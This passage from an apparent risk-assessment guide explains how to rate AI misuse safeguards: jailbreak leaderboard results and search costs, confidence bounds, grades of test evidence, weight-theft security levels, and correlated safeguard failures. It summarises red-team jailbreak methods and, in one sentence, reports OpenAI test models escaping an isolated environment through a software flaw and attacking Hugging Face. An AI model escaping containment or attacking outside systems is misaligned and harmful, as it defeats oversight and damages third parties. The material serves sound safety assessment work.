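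Bounty reports also differ in importance. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum that would give each cyber jailbreak up to three points for each of four qualities: how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it supports, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the scale before then.

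A jailbreak scores zero for capability on the scale if it offers nothing beyond what other available tools can do. That works for estimating added risk, but in a risk register that uses the no-safeguards baseline, the same jailbreak still counts as a safeguard failure because the model helps with the crime.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer designed 500 more. They then ran all 1,500 against four leading models in late June and July 2026, using the same requests for each model.

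The 360 test requests covered the five domains in the coverage table, with 72 in each. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed and that had little or no legitimate use. The other half were simpler and openly malicious. To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

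| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were clearly easier to jailbreak than the other two models. Random search found universal jailbreaks for both with little effort, and 77% of the expert-designed attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain. This evidence rules out a rating of "strong" for either model's safeguards as a whole. In biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Biology was also the only domain where every developer blocked most direct requests before they reached the model.

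The dollar figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they depend on the method of calculation. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. An alternative method in the full study, which allows for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably, gives $206. If the attacker skips the quick first check and fully tests every candidate, the figure is $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind these estimates.

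Several features of the test may make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Most importantly, Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the attack based on the model's responses until it works. They excluded these attacks because of the cost, but note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best results.

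The automated scoring also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a sample of 600 responses that people checked, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses. If it missed jailbreaks at the same rate for every attack, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it covered, so the miss rate for those models is unknown.

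Other limitations of the testing could raise or lower the rating. The testers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone complete a crime. They sent ordinary chat messages and did not test models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

### What a result of "no break found" supports

When a red team fails to break a model, the developer learns that a break would take more effort than the team spent, or a different approach. This result gives a lower bound on effort, but it doesn't support any particular percentage for how effective the safeguards are.

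Tests of GPT-5.5 show how far actual vulnerability can exceed the bound. Timm and colleagues also attacked this model and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. But according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts at the UK AI Security Institute had already found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic use. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests. Even so, an assessor who had only the FAR.AI result would have had no sign that a skilled team could completely defeat an earlier configuration.

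If none of *n* random trials succeeds, the true success rate is probably no higher than about 3/*n*, a 95% confidence limit known as the "rule of three". With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, up to about 0.3% of all such attacks could still work. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so some 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist despite that result.

The estimate of more than $14,000 also comes from the rule of three. If a universal jailbreak exists among these combinations, finding it by FAR.AI's method would probably cost at least that much. That is less than half the $30,000 budget limit for a novice in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case. A determined novice with the right software could afford the search, and the bound does not apply to an expert who adapts the attack.

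To estimate how effective safeguards are from the effort needed to break them, an assessor needs to know how many attackers would give up before putting in that much effort. Suppose a red team needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak and a typical attacker needs 40 times as long, or about seven weeks of full-time work (280 hours). In the example, 150 of the 200 serious attackers give up after a month, and they account for 3 of the 10 events expected each year without safeguards.

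If nobody shares the method, those 150 people fail and the other 50 break the safeguards. Leaving aside account bans and the time attackers lose, the safeguards prevent 3 of the 10 events, so they are 30% effective. If somebody publishes the method and it keeps working, all 200 can use it and effectiveness falls to about zero. To be 99% effective, the safeguards would have to stop nearly everyone, including people willing to spend a year.

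The calculation uses invented figures, but it shows which facts are missing when a developer goes straight from "our red team found nothing" to "99%". The developer would also need to estimate the attackers' skill and persistence, the chance that a jailbreak spreads, and how quickly its staff would detect and fix it, which it can't do from test results alone.

### How other fields treat untested controls

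International Standard on Auditing 315, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2019, covers the risk that a company's accounts contain a serious error. If an auditor does not plan to test whether the company's controls operate effectively, the standard requires the auditor to set this risk equal to the inherent risk, which means *q* is 1 in the formula.

The auditor may believe that the controls are good, but under the rule that belief cannot affect the rating until tests support it. In the example, the rule would set the residual risk at 10 events a year, because the team's register contains a claim but no test results.

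IEC 62304, a 2006 international standard for medical software, sorts software into safety classes that determine how carefully the manufacturer must develop and check it. If a hazard could arise from the software failing to behave as specified, the manufacturer must assume that the probability of failure is 100%. A 2015 amendment kept this assumption for classification but let manufacturers count protective measures outside the software.

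The manufacturer can't avoid the assumption by testing the software, because the class determines how much testing the software needs. An AI developer could likewise decide how thoroughly to test a classifier by asking what would happen if it failed completely. The auditing rule fits the residual rating better, since it lets a company earn credit by testing.

Giving untested safeguards no credit, which means setting *q* to 1, nearly always overstates the risk because almost any classifier stops some misuse. A company that followed this rule might delay a useful product or spend money in the wrong place, but it can easily correct the error by running a test. Giving an untested safeguard too much credit is an error that can stay in a risk register for years if serious events are rare. Neither rule settles how much credit a tested safeguard deserves. An ordinary audit test would not be enough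 for AI, because it would confirm that the classifier ran on a sample of days without showing what happens when a capable person tries to get around it.

### Grades of evidence

A company can extend the auditors' rule by setting a maximum credit for each kind of test. The percentages in the table below are illustrative and don't come from any standard. They apply to refusal training and classifiers together, and the last column uses the example's inherent risk of 10 events a year.

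Each percentage is a maximum, and the assessor enters a lower figure if the test results point to one. A universal jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed can reduce the credit to zero, even if a respected team found it. The credit applies only where records show that the safeguards ran. The register should give the test date because safeguards can weaken over time.

Tests with undisguised requests justify only a very low ceiling, since the serious attackers in the example would not stop at a first refusal. Tests with known attacks justify a higher one because many people will use whatever they can find online. Only adaptive attacks on the complete system can raise the ceiling above 50%, because they come closest to what a skilled attacker would do. The ceiling is higher when independent testers run these attacks than when the developer's own staff do, because staff have an interest in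 the result and may share the designers' blind spots. Even independent testing doesn't justify a ceiling of 99%, because its best possible result shows only that breaking the safeguards takes more effort than the testers spent.

| Grade | Evidence | Maximum effectiveness | Minimum *q* | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Untested | Plans, product descriptions or a supplier's assurance | 0% | 1 | 10 |
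| 1. Direct requests | High refusal rate on a fixed set of undisguised requests | 10% | 0.9 | 9 |
| 2. Known attacks | No universal jailbreak in a broad test with attacks that don't adapt, such as that of Timm and colleagues | 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3. Developer's adaptive attacks | No universal jailbreak after long red teaming of the complete system by the developer | 80% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 4. Independently tested under adaptive attack | No universal jailbreak after long red teaming of the complete system by skilled outsiders with freedom to choose their methods | 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

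## Rating weight security when there are few attacks to count

The grades for refusal training and classifiers are based on tests in which people attack a safeguard hundreds or thousands of times. There is no such record for weight security, because serious attempts to steal a leading model are rare and a developer may never notice a successful one. A developer also can't take back stolen weights, whereas it can repair a classifier after a jailbreak.

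*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, found at least one and possibly two permanent leaks of models that were then among the world's best. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Two cases are too few for the methods in the previous section. With 1,000 failed attacks, the 95% upper limit on the success rate was about 0.3%. With only three serious theft attempts, all failed, the limit would be about 63%. A developer usually doesn't know how many attempts there were.

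### Security levels

RAND rates security by which attackers a system could stop, so it does not need many past cases. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to a class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
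| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or casting a wide net | Storage of weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for all work with the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
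| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the attacker at this level as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Their standard is a first draft, written for a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

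RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can "likely" stop a cybercrime syndicate but gives no probability, so the security level can't be read as an effectiveness percentage. The chance of a theft also depends on how many syndicates try.

The level also has to hold for every route to the weights. RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strong protection in one category doesn't compensate for gaps in another. An assessor therefore shouldn't average the results. If a company has excellent network security but has forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, that copy determines the rating.

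### Turning a security claim into a register entry

A register entry for weight security needs to list both the attackers the weights are secure against, such as criminal groups, and those who might still succeed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists both for models under ASL-3, the stronger of the company's two sets of safeguards.

| Field | Entry based on Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
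| Claim | Most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights |
| Attackers covered | Most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies; unsophisticated insiders |
| Attackers not covered | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company; about 10 non-state groups with state-level resources or backing; insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
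| Published evidence | A list of ten notable controls, without test results |

The claim is close to SL3 for criminal groups but weaker than SL3 for insiders, because RAND includes disgruntled employees in SL3 and Anthropic excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. The exclusion may also cover some outsiders, since a person who obtains a contractor's access key can sometimes do what an insider can.

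Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reasoned that its main biological and chemical threat involved large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them access to one, and that few employees could steal the model. But the number of potential thieves is a poor guide to the harm, because a single employee could publish the weights for everyone. Anthropic considers a widely available stolen model unlikely, partly because the thief would have to distribute it without the company noticing and stopping the distribution. But closing a website wouldn't delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

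The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry, but for itself it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. In February, the company judged that its models were below an earlier version of this threshold. In a risk register, the recommendation can serve as a target, but the residual rating has to reflect the security in place.

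The entry should also specify what the claim covers and where it applies. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so an assessor would ask whether the same controls apply on all four. Research ideas need a separate entry. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some can leak in a brief conversation, and a rival who learned enough of them might build a comparable model without stealing any weights.

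Once the classes of attacker are on paper, the assessor can estimate the chance of theft for each one. The figures below are invented.

| Attackers | Chance of a serious attempt in a year | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Insiders with access | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| State programmes | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Total | | | About 5% |

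A developer with these figures could truthfully say that its weights are secure against criminal groups, yet four-fifths of the risk would come from the other two classes. If it halved criminal groups' chance of stealing the weights, the total risk would fall only from 5% to 4.5%.

### What a quiet year shows

Suppose a year passes and the developer detects no theft. Before the year began, the assessor put the chance of a theft at 5%, and the security team has a 50% chance of detecting one. In 1,000 such years, there would be about 50 thefts, of which the team would detect 25. The other 975 years would look quiet, but 25 of them would contain an undetected theft. The chance that somebody stole the weights during a quiet year is therefore 25 in 975, or about 2.6%:

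(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026

The quiet year roughly halves the estimate, and it does so only because of the assumed chance of detection.

| Chance of detecting a theft | Chance of a theft, given a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

For the most capable attackers, the upper rows are probably more realistic. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. An assessor who counts only known attacks will underestimate these groups.

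The escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026 shows that outsiders may notice a failure of isolation before the developer announces it, although the incident was not a weight theft. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models got out of what OpenAI called a "highly isolated environment" through a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face, the AI hosting company they attacked, warned the public about a breach the week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

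The 2.6% applies to the year just ended. A quiet year is much weaker evidence about the next one. Suppose the assessor thinks the annual chance of theft is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, for an average of 5%. One quiet year lowers that average to 4.9%, and ten quiet years lower it only to 4.2%.

Meanwhile, the chance that someone already has a copy of the weights grows. If the annual chance of theft stays at 5% and the team detects half of all thefts in the year they happen, then after three years without a detected theft there is a 7.5% chance that someone has stolen the weights. A risk register that covers only the current year leaves out the chance of an earlier, undetected theft.

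### What theft does to the other safeguards

Someone who steals a model's weights needs little else to use it. RAND says the thief would also need computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. It estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about 750 words, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

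The developer's classifiers, access limits and monitoring don't apply to a stolen copy of a model, and a little further training can undo its refusals. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from its training data, but thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect by training the model further.

For anyone who holds the weights, the failure fraction *q* therefore returns to about 1, and the residual risk to roughly the inherent level. The effect on the register depends on who has the weights. In the running example, 200 people a year make a serious attempt at the crime. If a thief keeps the weights private, most of those people still face the safeguards, and the residual risk stays near the claimed 0.1 events a year. But if a state uses the stolen model in its own weapons programme, that is a different event and needs its own row. If the thief publishes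 the weights, all 200 people can use an unprotected model, and the expected number of events rises to 10 a year.

Even a small chance of publication matters. Suppose one theft in five ends with the weights in public, so that the annual chance is 1%. The expected number of events in the first year is then:

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.2

This is twice the figure in the team's register. Better classifiers would barely reduce the added part. If the developer raised the effectiveness of its other safeguards from 99% to 99.9%, the first term would fall to about 0.01, but the second would stay at 0.1. The harm from a theft would also continue in later years, until the stolen model no longer gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

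When a developer publishes its own weights, anyone can immediately get them without stealing them. RAND observes that securing particular copies no longer has any value after such a release. The developer may still run classifiers on its own website, but they can't be counted in the register as reducing the risk from people who download the model. Refusal training and data filtering should count only to the extent that tests show they survive further training. Without such tests, the residual rating equals the inherent rating.

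The added risk of an open release can still be small if equally capable models are already public. But the developer has to be right about the inherent risk before it publishes. If it later finds that weak elicitation made the model look safer than it is, it can't add a classifier to the copies other people already have.

### What the evidence can support

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a company's systems. RAND's benchmarks for SL3 call for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to test what insiders could do. If the team reaches the weights, the developer knows the security is inadequate against attackers of similar skill. If it fails, the developer has a lower bound on the effort required, as with a failed search for a jailbreak. That bound is little help in judging security against a state, which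 can spend years on the operation and bribe or threaten employees in ways a testing company can't.

Penetration tests can also measure the detection rate, which is otherwise an assumption in the quiet-year calculation. Suppose a red team stages 20 thefts and the security staff notice 10. The estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. After a quiet year, the chance of an undetected theft would be between 1.4% and 3.7%, if real thieves are no harder to spot than the red team.

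An assessor can calculate the effect of some controls directly. Anthropic, for example, limits how quickly data can leave its sensitive systems. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them over the network. An assessor can check both numbers without waiting for an attack, but the limit doesn't stop a thief who carries out a disk. Some of the experts RAND interviewed called such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

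Expert estimates cover attackers that nobody can hire for a test. RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of attack was for each class of attacker. It revised the scores in several rounds and held workshops to discuss them. The scores help an assessor decide which methods a defence has to address, but they can't be converted into the chance of theft at a particular developer, because each score covers one step of a theft and generally assumes a victim with only basic security.

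The experts' views were fairly close on amateurs and criminals but diverged on states, where the estimates matter most. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A single percentage for state attackers would hide this disagreement, so the register should give a range. Estimates of what an attack would cost don't resolve the disagreement, because a state that has already developed its tools can reuse them cheaply.

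Audits are most useful for judging operating effectiveness. An auditor can check whether a company had the controls a standard requires and whether they ran throughout the audit period, which a short penetration test can't show. Anthropic reports that it has tried to align its security programme broadly with several standards, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. A company's report of alignment is weaker evidence than an auditor's finding, so an assessor should ask for the audit report and check that it covered the systems holding the weights.

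Whether the controls would stop a capable attacker depends on the standard. RAND describes its own benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so "audited to SL3" has no settled meaning. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues mainly covers measures that take years to prepare and leaves many others to later versions. In a study of sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND treats verification as one of four elements of a working compliance regime, alongside capable institutions, security requirements and enforcement. RAND concluded that even in those sectors, requirements and resources don't reliably protect against foreign states, citing a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure.

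A strong penetration test and a clean audit can together justify some credit against criminal groups, but neither justifies much against states or insiders with access. Under the auditors' rule from the previous section, the assessor gives no credit without a relevant test, so every attempt by those two classes counts as a success. In the invented table, the chance of theft by insiders rises from 1% to 2% and by states from 3% to 10%, which brings the total to about 13%. A developer that finds this too pessimistic can use a range from outside experts instead, as long as the register labels it a judgment and names the people who made it.

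## Calculating residual risk from uncertain effectiveness

The team's register still shows a residual risk of 0.1 events a year, which is 10 events a year without safeguards multiplied by a failure fraction (*q*) of 0.01. The available kinds of evidence leave real doubt about any *q* that low. An assessor can include this doubt in the calculation by giving *q* more than one possible value.

### Two possible values for *q*

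Suppose the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the team is right and *q* is 0.01. The other 20% is the chance that the safeguards have a serious weakness and *q* is 0.5, so that half the risk gets through. To find the mean, the assessor multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results:

(0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.108

The expected number of events is therefore 10 × 0.108, or 1.08 a year. That is almost 11 times the figure in the register and more than twice the board's limit of 0.5.

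| State of the safeguards | Probability | *q* | Events a year in this state | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 80% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Seriously weak | 20% | 0.5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | 0.108 | | 1.08 |

About 93% of the expected events come from the weak state. If the developer improved the safeguards so that *q* was zero whenever they worked as claimed, the mean would fall only to 1 event a year. Halving the probability of the weak state would lower it to 0.59.

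The developer faces either one event every ten years or five every year, and it doesn't know which, so the mean of 1.08 events a year describes neither case. The register should therefore give both the mean and the 20% chance of exceeding the board's limit. Readers who saw only the mean would think the problem was a moderate excess, when the true rate is either well below the limit or ten times it. The 20% isn't enough by itself either, because it doesn't show how large the excess would be.

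Two common shortcuts understate the residual risk. The first uses only the most likely value of *q*, which gives 0.1 events a year but ignores the weak state. The second averages ratings on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, as many risk scales do. This gives a *q* of about 0.022 and 0.22 events a year, which is within the limit but below the expected number of events.

With an average of five serious events a year, the chance of a year without any would be less than 1%. The developer would therefore soon learn that its safeguards were in the weak state, but only after some of the crimes it was trying to prevent had happened.

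### Where the 20% comes from

An assessor has to judge the probability of a serious weakness, but can build that judgment from smaller ones. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a red-team result is a cautious guide to real use only if four claims hold. The test requests must represent what attackers would ask. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the live service. The red team must be more capable than a typical novice, with comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed. The model must behave in the test as it does in real use.

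If an assessor is 95% sure of each of four claims, the 5% doubts add up to as much as a 20% chance that at least one claim is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to an argument that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, confidence in every claim must be at least 95%, and if it is exactly 95% for one claim, all the others must be certain. The paper concludes that such confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve.

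In the example, the mean stays within the board's limit only if the probability of the weak state is about 8% or less, so the assessor would need to be about 98% sure of each of the four claims.

The ceiling on credit for each grade of evidence still applies to the mean. A mean *q* of 0.108 means 89% effectiveness, which is below the 95% ceiling for safeguards that skilled outsiders have tested. If only the developer's own staff had tested them, the ceiling would be 80%, and the assessor would have to enter 2 events a year instead of 1.08.

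### What a run of clean tests supports

A developer might prefer to replace these judgments with a statistic, and the rule of three seems to provide one. If each trial has a probability *p* of breaking the safeguards, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail to break them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

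Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a break | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A run of 300 trials without a break supports a claim that at most about 1% of such trials would break the safeguard. One break among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

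The board's limit in the example requires a *q* of at most 0.05. The bound on the success rate would also be a bound on *q* only if each attacker made one random attempt of the kind in the test and learned nothing from anyone else. In that case, 60 clean trials would be enough.

A test with no successful attacks in 300 trials can't rule out a success rate slightly below 1%. Real attackers keep searching, and at that rate, one who makes 300 independent attempts has nearly a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

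The rule treats safeguard failures as independent, but attackers also share methods, so failures cluster after someone publishes a jailbreak.

The trials may also not be independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 techniques in 10 wordings each, and all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that test results depend on one another. A very long run without failures can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence in the software, because correlated tests could also produce such a run. The exception is software that might have no faults at all, such as a very simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, but a language model's safeguards are far more complex. *The Unnecessity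 of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to calculate a bound despite such doubts. The assessor states how likely the tests are to be independent, and the method finds the least favourable result consistent with that belief.

The rule of three is more useful for failures that nobody is trying to cause. If a developer sends 300 test requests through its live service at random times and the classifiers screen all of them, it has reasonable evidence that less than about 1% of ordinary traffic goes unscreened.

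### From attackers' effort to risk

The alternative is to measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, estimate how many attackers would make that effort, and subtract the crimes that would happen anyway. Clymer and colleagues set out a full method for this.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a person would need to commit the crime. Red teamers then try to get the protected model to fulfil as many as they can, in any order. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The developer plots each red teamer's progress against the time they spent.

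Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to replace a banned account to their recorded time. A second team measures this replacement time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer combines the results into a curve, *E*(*r*), which gives the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

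The model needs six other inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Number of attempts at the crime in a year | Expert estimates |
| *D* | Damage from each success | Expert estimates |
| *T* | How long different people persist | Expert estimates |
| *p*(none) | Chance of success after a given time, without the model | Expert estimates |
| *p*(pre) | Chance of success after a given time, with the unprotected model | Expert estimates using capability tests |
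| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes in a given time | Expert estimates using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red-team tests |

An attacker with the unprotected model takes *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*). Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker's chance of success is the same at both points:

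*p*(post) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(pre) at time *r*/*Q*

In other words, the safeguards delay the attacker. Some people run out of patience during the delay, and the rest have less time for the crime itself. The developer averages the chance of success over everyone who makes an attempt, then calculates:

added risk = *a* × *D* × (average chance with the protected model − average chance without the model)

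The running example has 200 attackers a year, and *D* is 1 because we are counting events instead of damage. Suppose the red-team results imply that the safeguards would delay a typical attacker by two months. Attackers willing to spend only one month never get through, so they go back to their other tools. Those willing to spend six months have four left for useful work, and those willing to spend a year have ten. Based on a curve drawn through the earlier figures, their chances of success are about 7% and 24%, respectively.

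| Time a person will spend | People a year | Chance without the model | Chance with the unprotected model | Chance with the protected model | Events with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 150 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 40 | 4% | 10% | 7% | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 10 | 18% | 30% | 24% | 2.4 |
| Total | 200 | | | | 5.8 |

Without the model there would be 4 events a year, so the added risk with the safeguards is 1.8 events a year. With the unprotected model the added risk was 6, so the safeguards are 70% effective against it. The no-safeguards baseline counts every crime in which the model helped. On that baseline, the 50 more persistent people still commit 5.2 of the original 10 crimes, and *q* is about 0.5.

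That is the same value as in the weak state of the earlier calculation. In this example, two months of delay provides less protection than it seems to. The result is close to the case the assessor feared, because the people who cause most of the remaining harm are willing to wait.

### The weakest assumptions in the model

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They acknowledge that some are false but say that a developer can make all of them cautious. This takes care, because they assume, for example, that attackers make the same requests as before, only more slowly. Taken literally, this would give the one-month group almost no chance of success, a lower chance than if the group had never tried the AI model. The table is therefore based on the assumption that the group gives up on the AI model early.

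Two other assumptions are harder to correct. The risk model uses a fixed number of attempts a year, and red teaming can't measure how many more people would try if a capable AI model were available. The risk model also treats each attempt as independent, which stops being true when attackers share a jailbreak. If a published method reduces the delay to zero, the added risk in the example returns to 6 events a year. An assessor can run the calculation once with the method private and once with it public, then weight the two results by their probabilities.

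The model also counts only the time that AI assistance saves. A person who lacks an essential skill might fail however long they worked alone, but succeed if an AI supplied that skill. The estimate would be too low unless the time curves reflected this.

Extrapolation is another weak point. A red team may work for a few weeks, while the most persistent attackers in the example spend a year, so their part of the curve extends well beyond the test data. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly for this reason.

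The method is also limited to novices, so experts and states need separate estimates. It works poorly where a few answers would be enough to cause serious harm, or where the harm would come too quickly for the developer to respond. Clymer and colleagues call their version "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

### Combining two safeguards

So far, one value of *q* has covered all the safeguards. Suppose the team instead lists refusal training and classifiers in separate rows and claims that each is 99% effective. If the two fail independently, their failure fractions multiply to 0.0001, and the residual risk is one event per thousand years.

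Suppose each safeguard has the same uncertainty as before, with an 80% chance that its *q* is 0.01 and a 20% chance that it is 0.5. If weakness in one is independent of weakness in the other, the mean for the pair is 0.108 × 0.108, or about 0.012. This is already more than a hundred times the claimed figure, and most of the mean comes from the 4% chance that both safeguards are weak.

If both are weak in the same state of the world, the chance of that state is 20% instead of 4%:

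(0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.050

The expected risk is then about 0.5 events a year, which is at the board's limit. Even this figure holds only if different attacks get past each safeguard when both are weak. If the same attacks defeat both, the second safeguard adds nothing, and the mean goes back to 0.108.

| Assumption | Mean *q* for the pair | Expected events a year | Chance of exceeding 0.5 a year |
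|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims are right and failures are independent | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Each may be weak, independently | 0.012 | 0.12 | 4% |
| Both are weak together | 0.050 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Both are weak together, and the same attacks defeat both | 0.108 | 1.08 | 20% |

The highest mean is more than a thousand times the lowest, although the team's claim for each safeguard is the same in every row. Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion when their failures are independent and 10% when their failures coincide perfectly.

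Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is always correct if the second rate is measured on the attacks that got past the first safeguard. Suppose refusal training fails on 1% of harmful requests, and a classifier stops 99% of ordinary harmful requests but only 60% of those disguised well enough to defeat refusal training. The combined *q* is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004, which is 40 times the 0.0001 given by multiplying the headline failure rates. A developer can measure the second rate directly by collecting the attacks that succeed against the model alone and running them against the complete system.

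### Why safeguards fail together

In a common-cause failure, one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once. Engineers sometimes estimate its effect with a "beta factor", the share of failures that two components have in common. If two safeguards each have a *q* of 0.01 and only a tenth of their failures are shared, the combined *q* is about 0.0011, which is 11 times what it would be if their failures were fully independent.

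AI safeguards can share many causes of failure. The developer may train the model and the classifier on similar examples, and an omission from its list of dangerous topics can affect both. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the classifier can even be another copy of the model it protects. A disguised request that gets past one copy may well get past the other.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment and found that such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two recent studies of code written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents and 23 models, and again found many shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues tested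 twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

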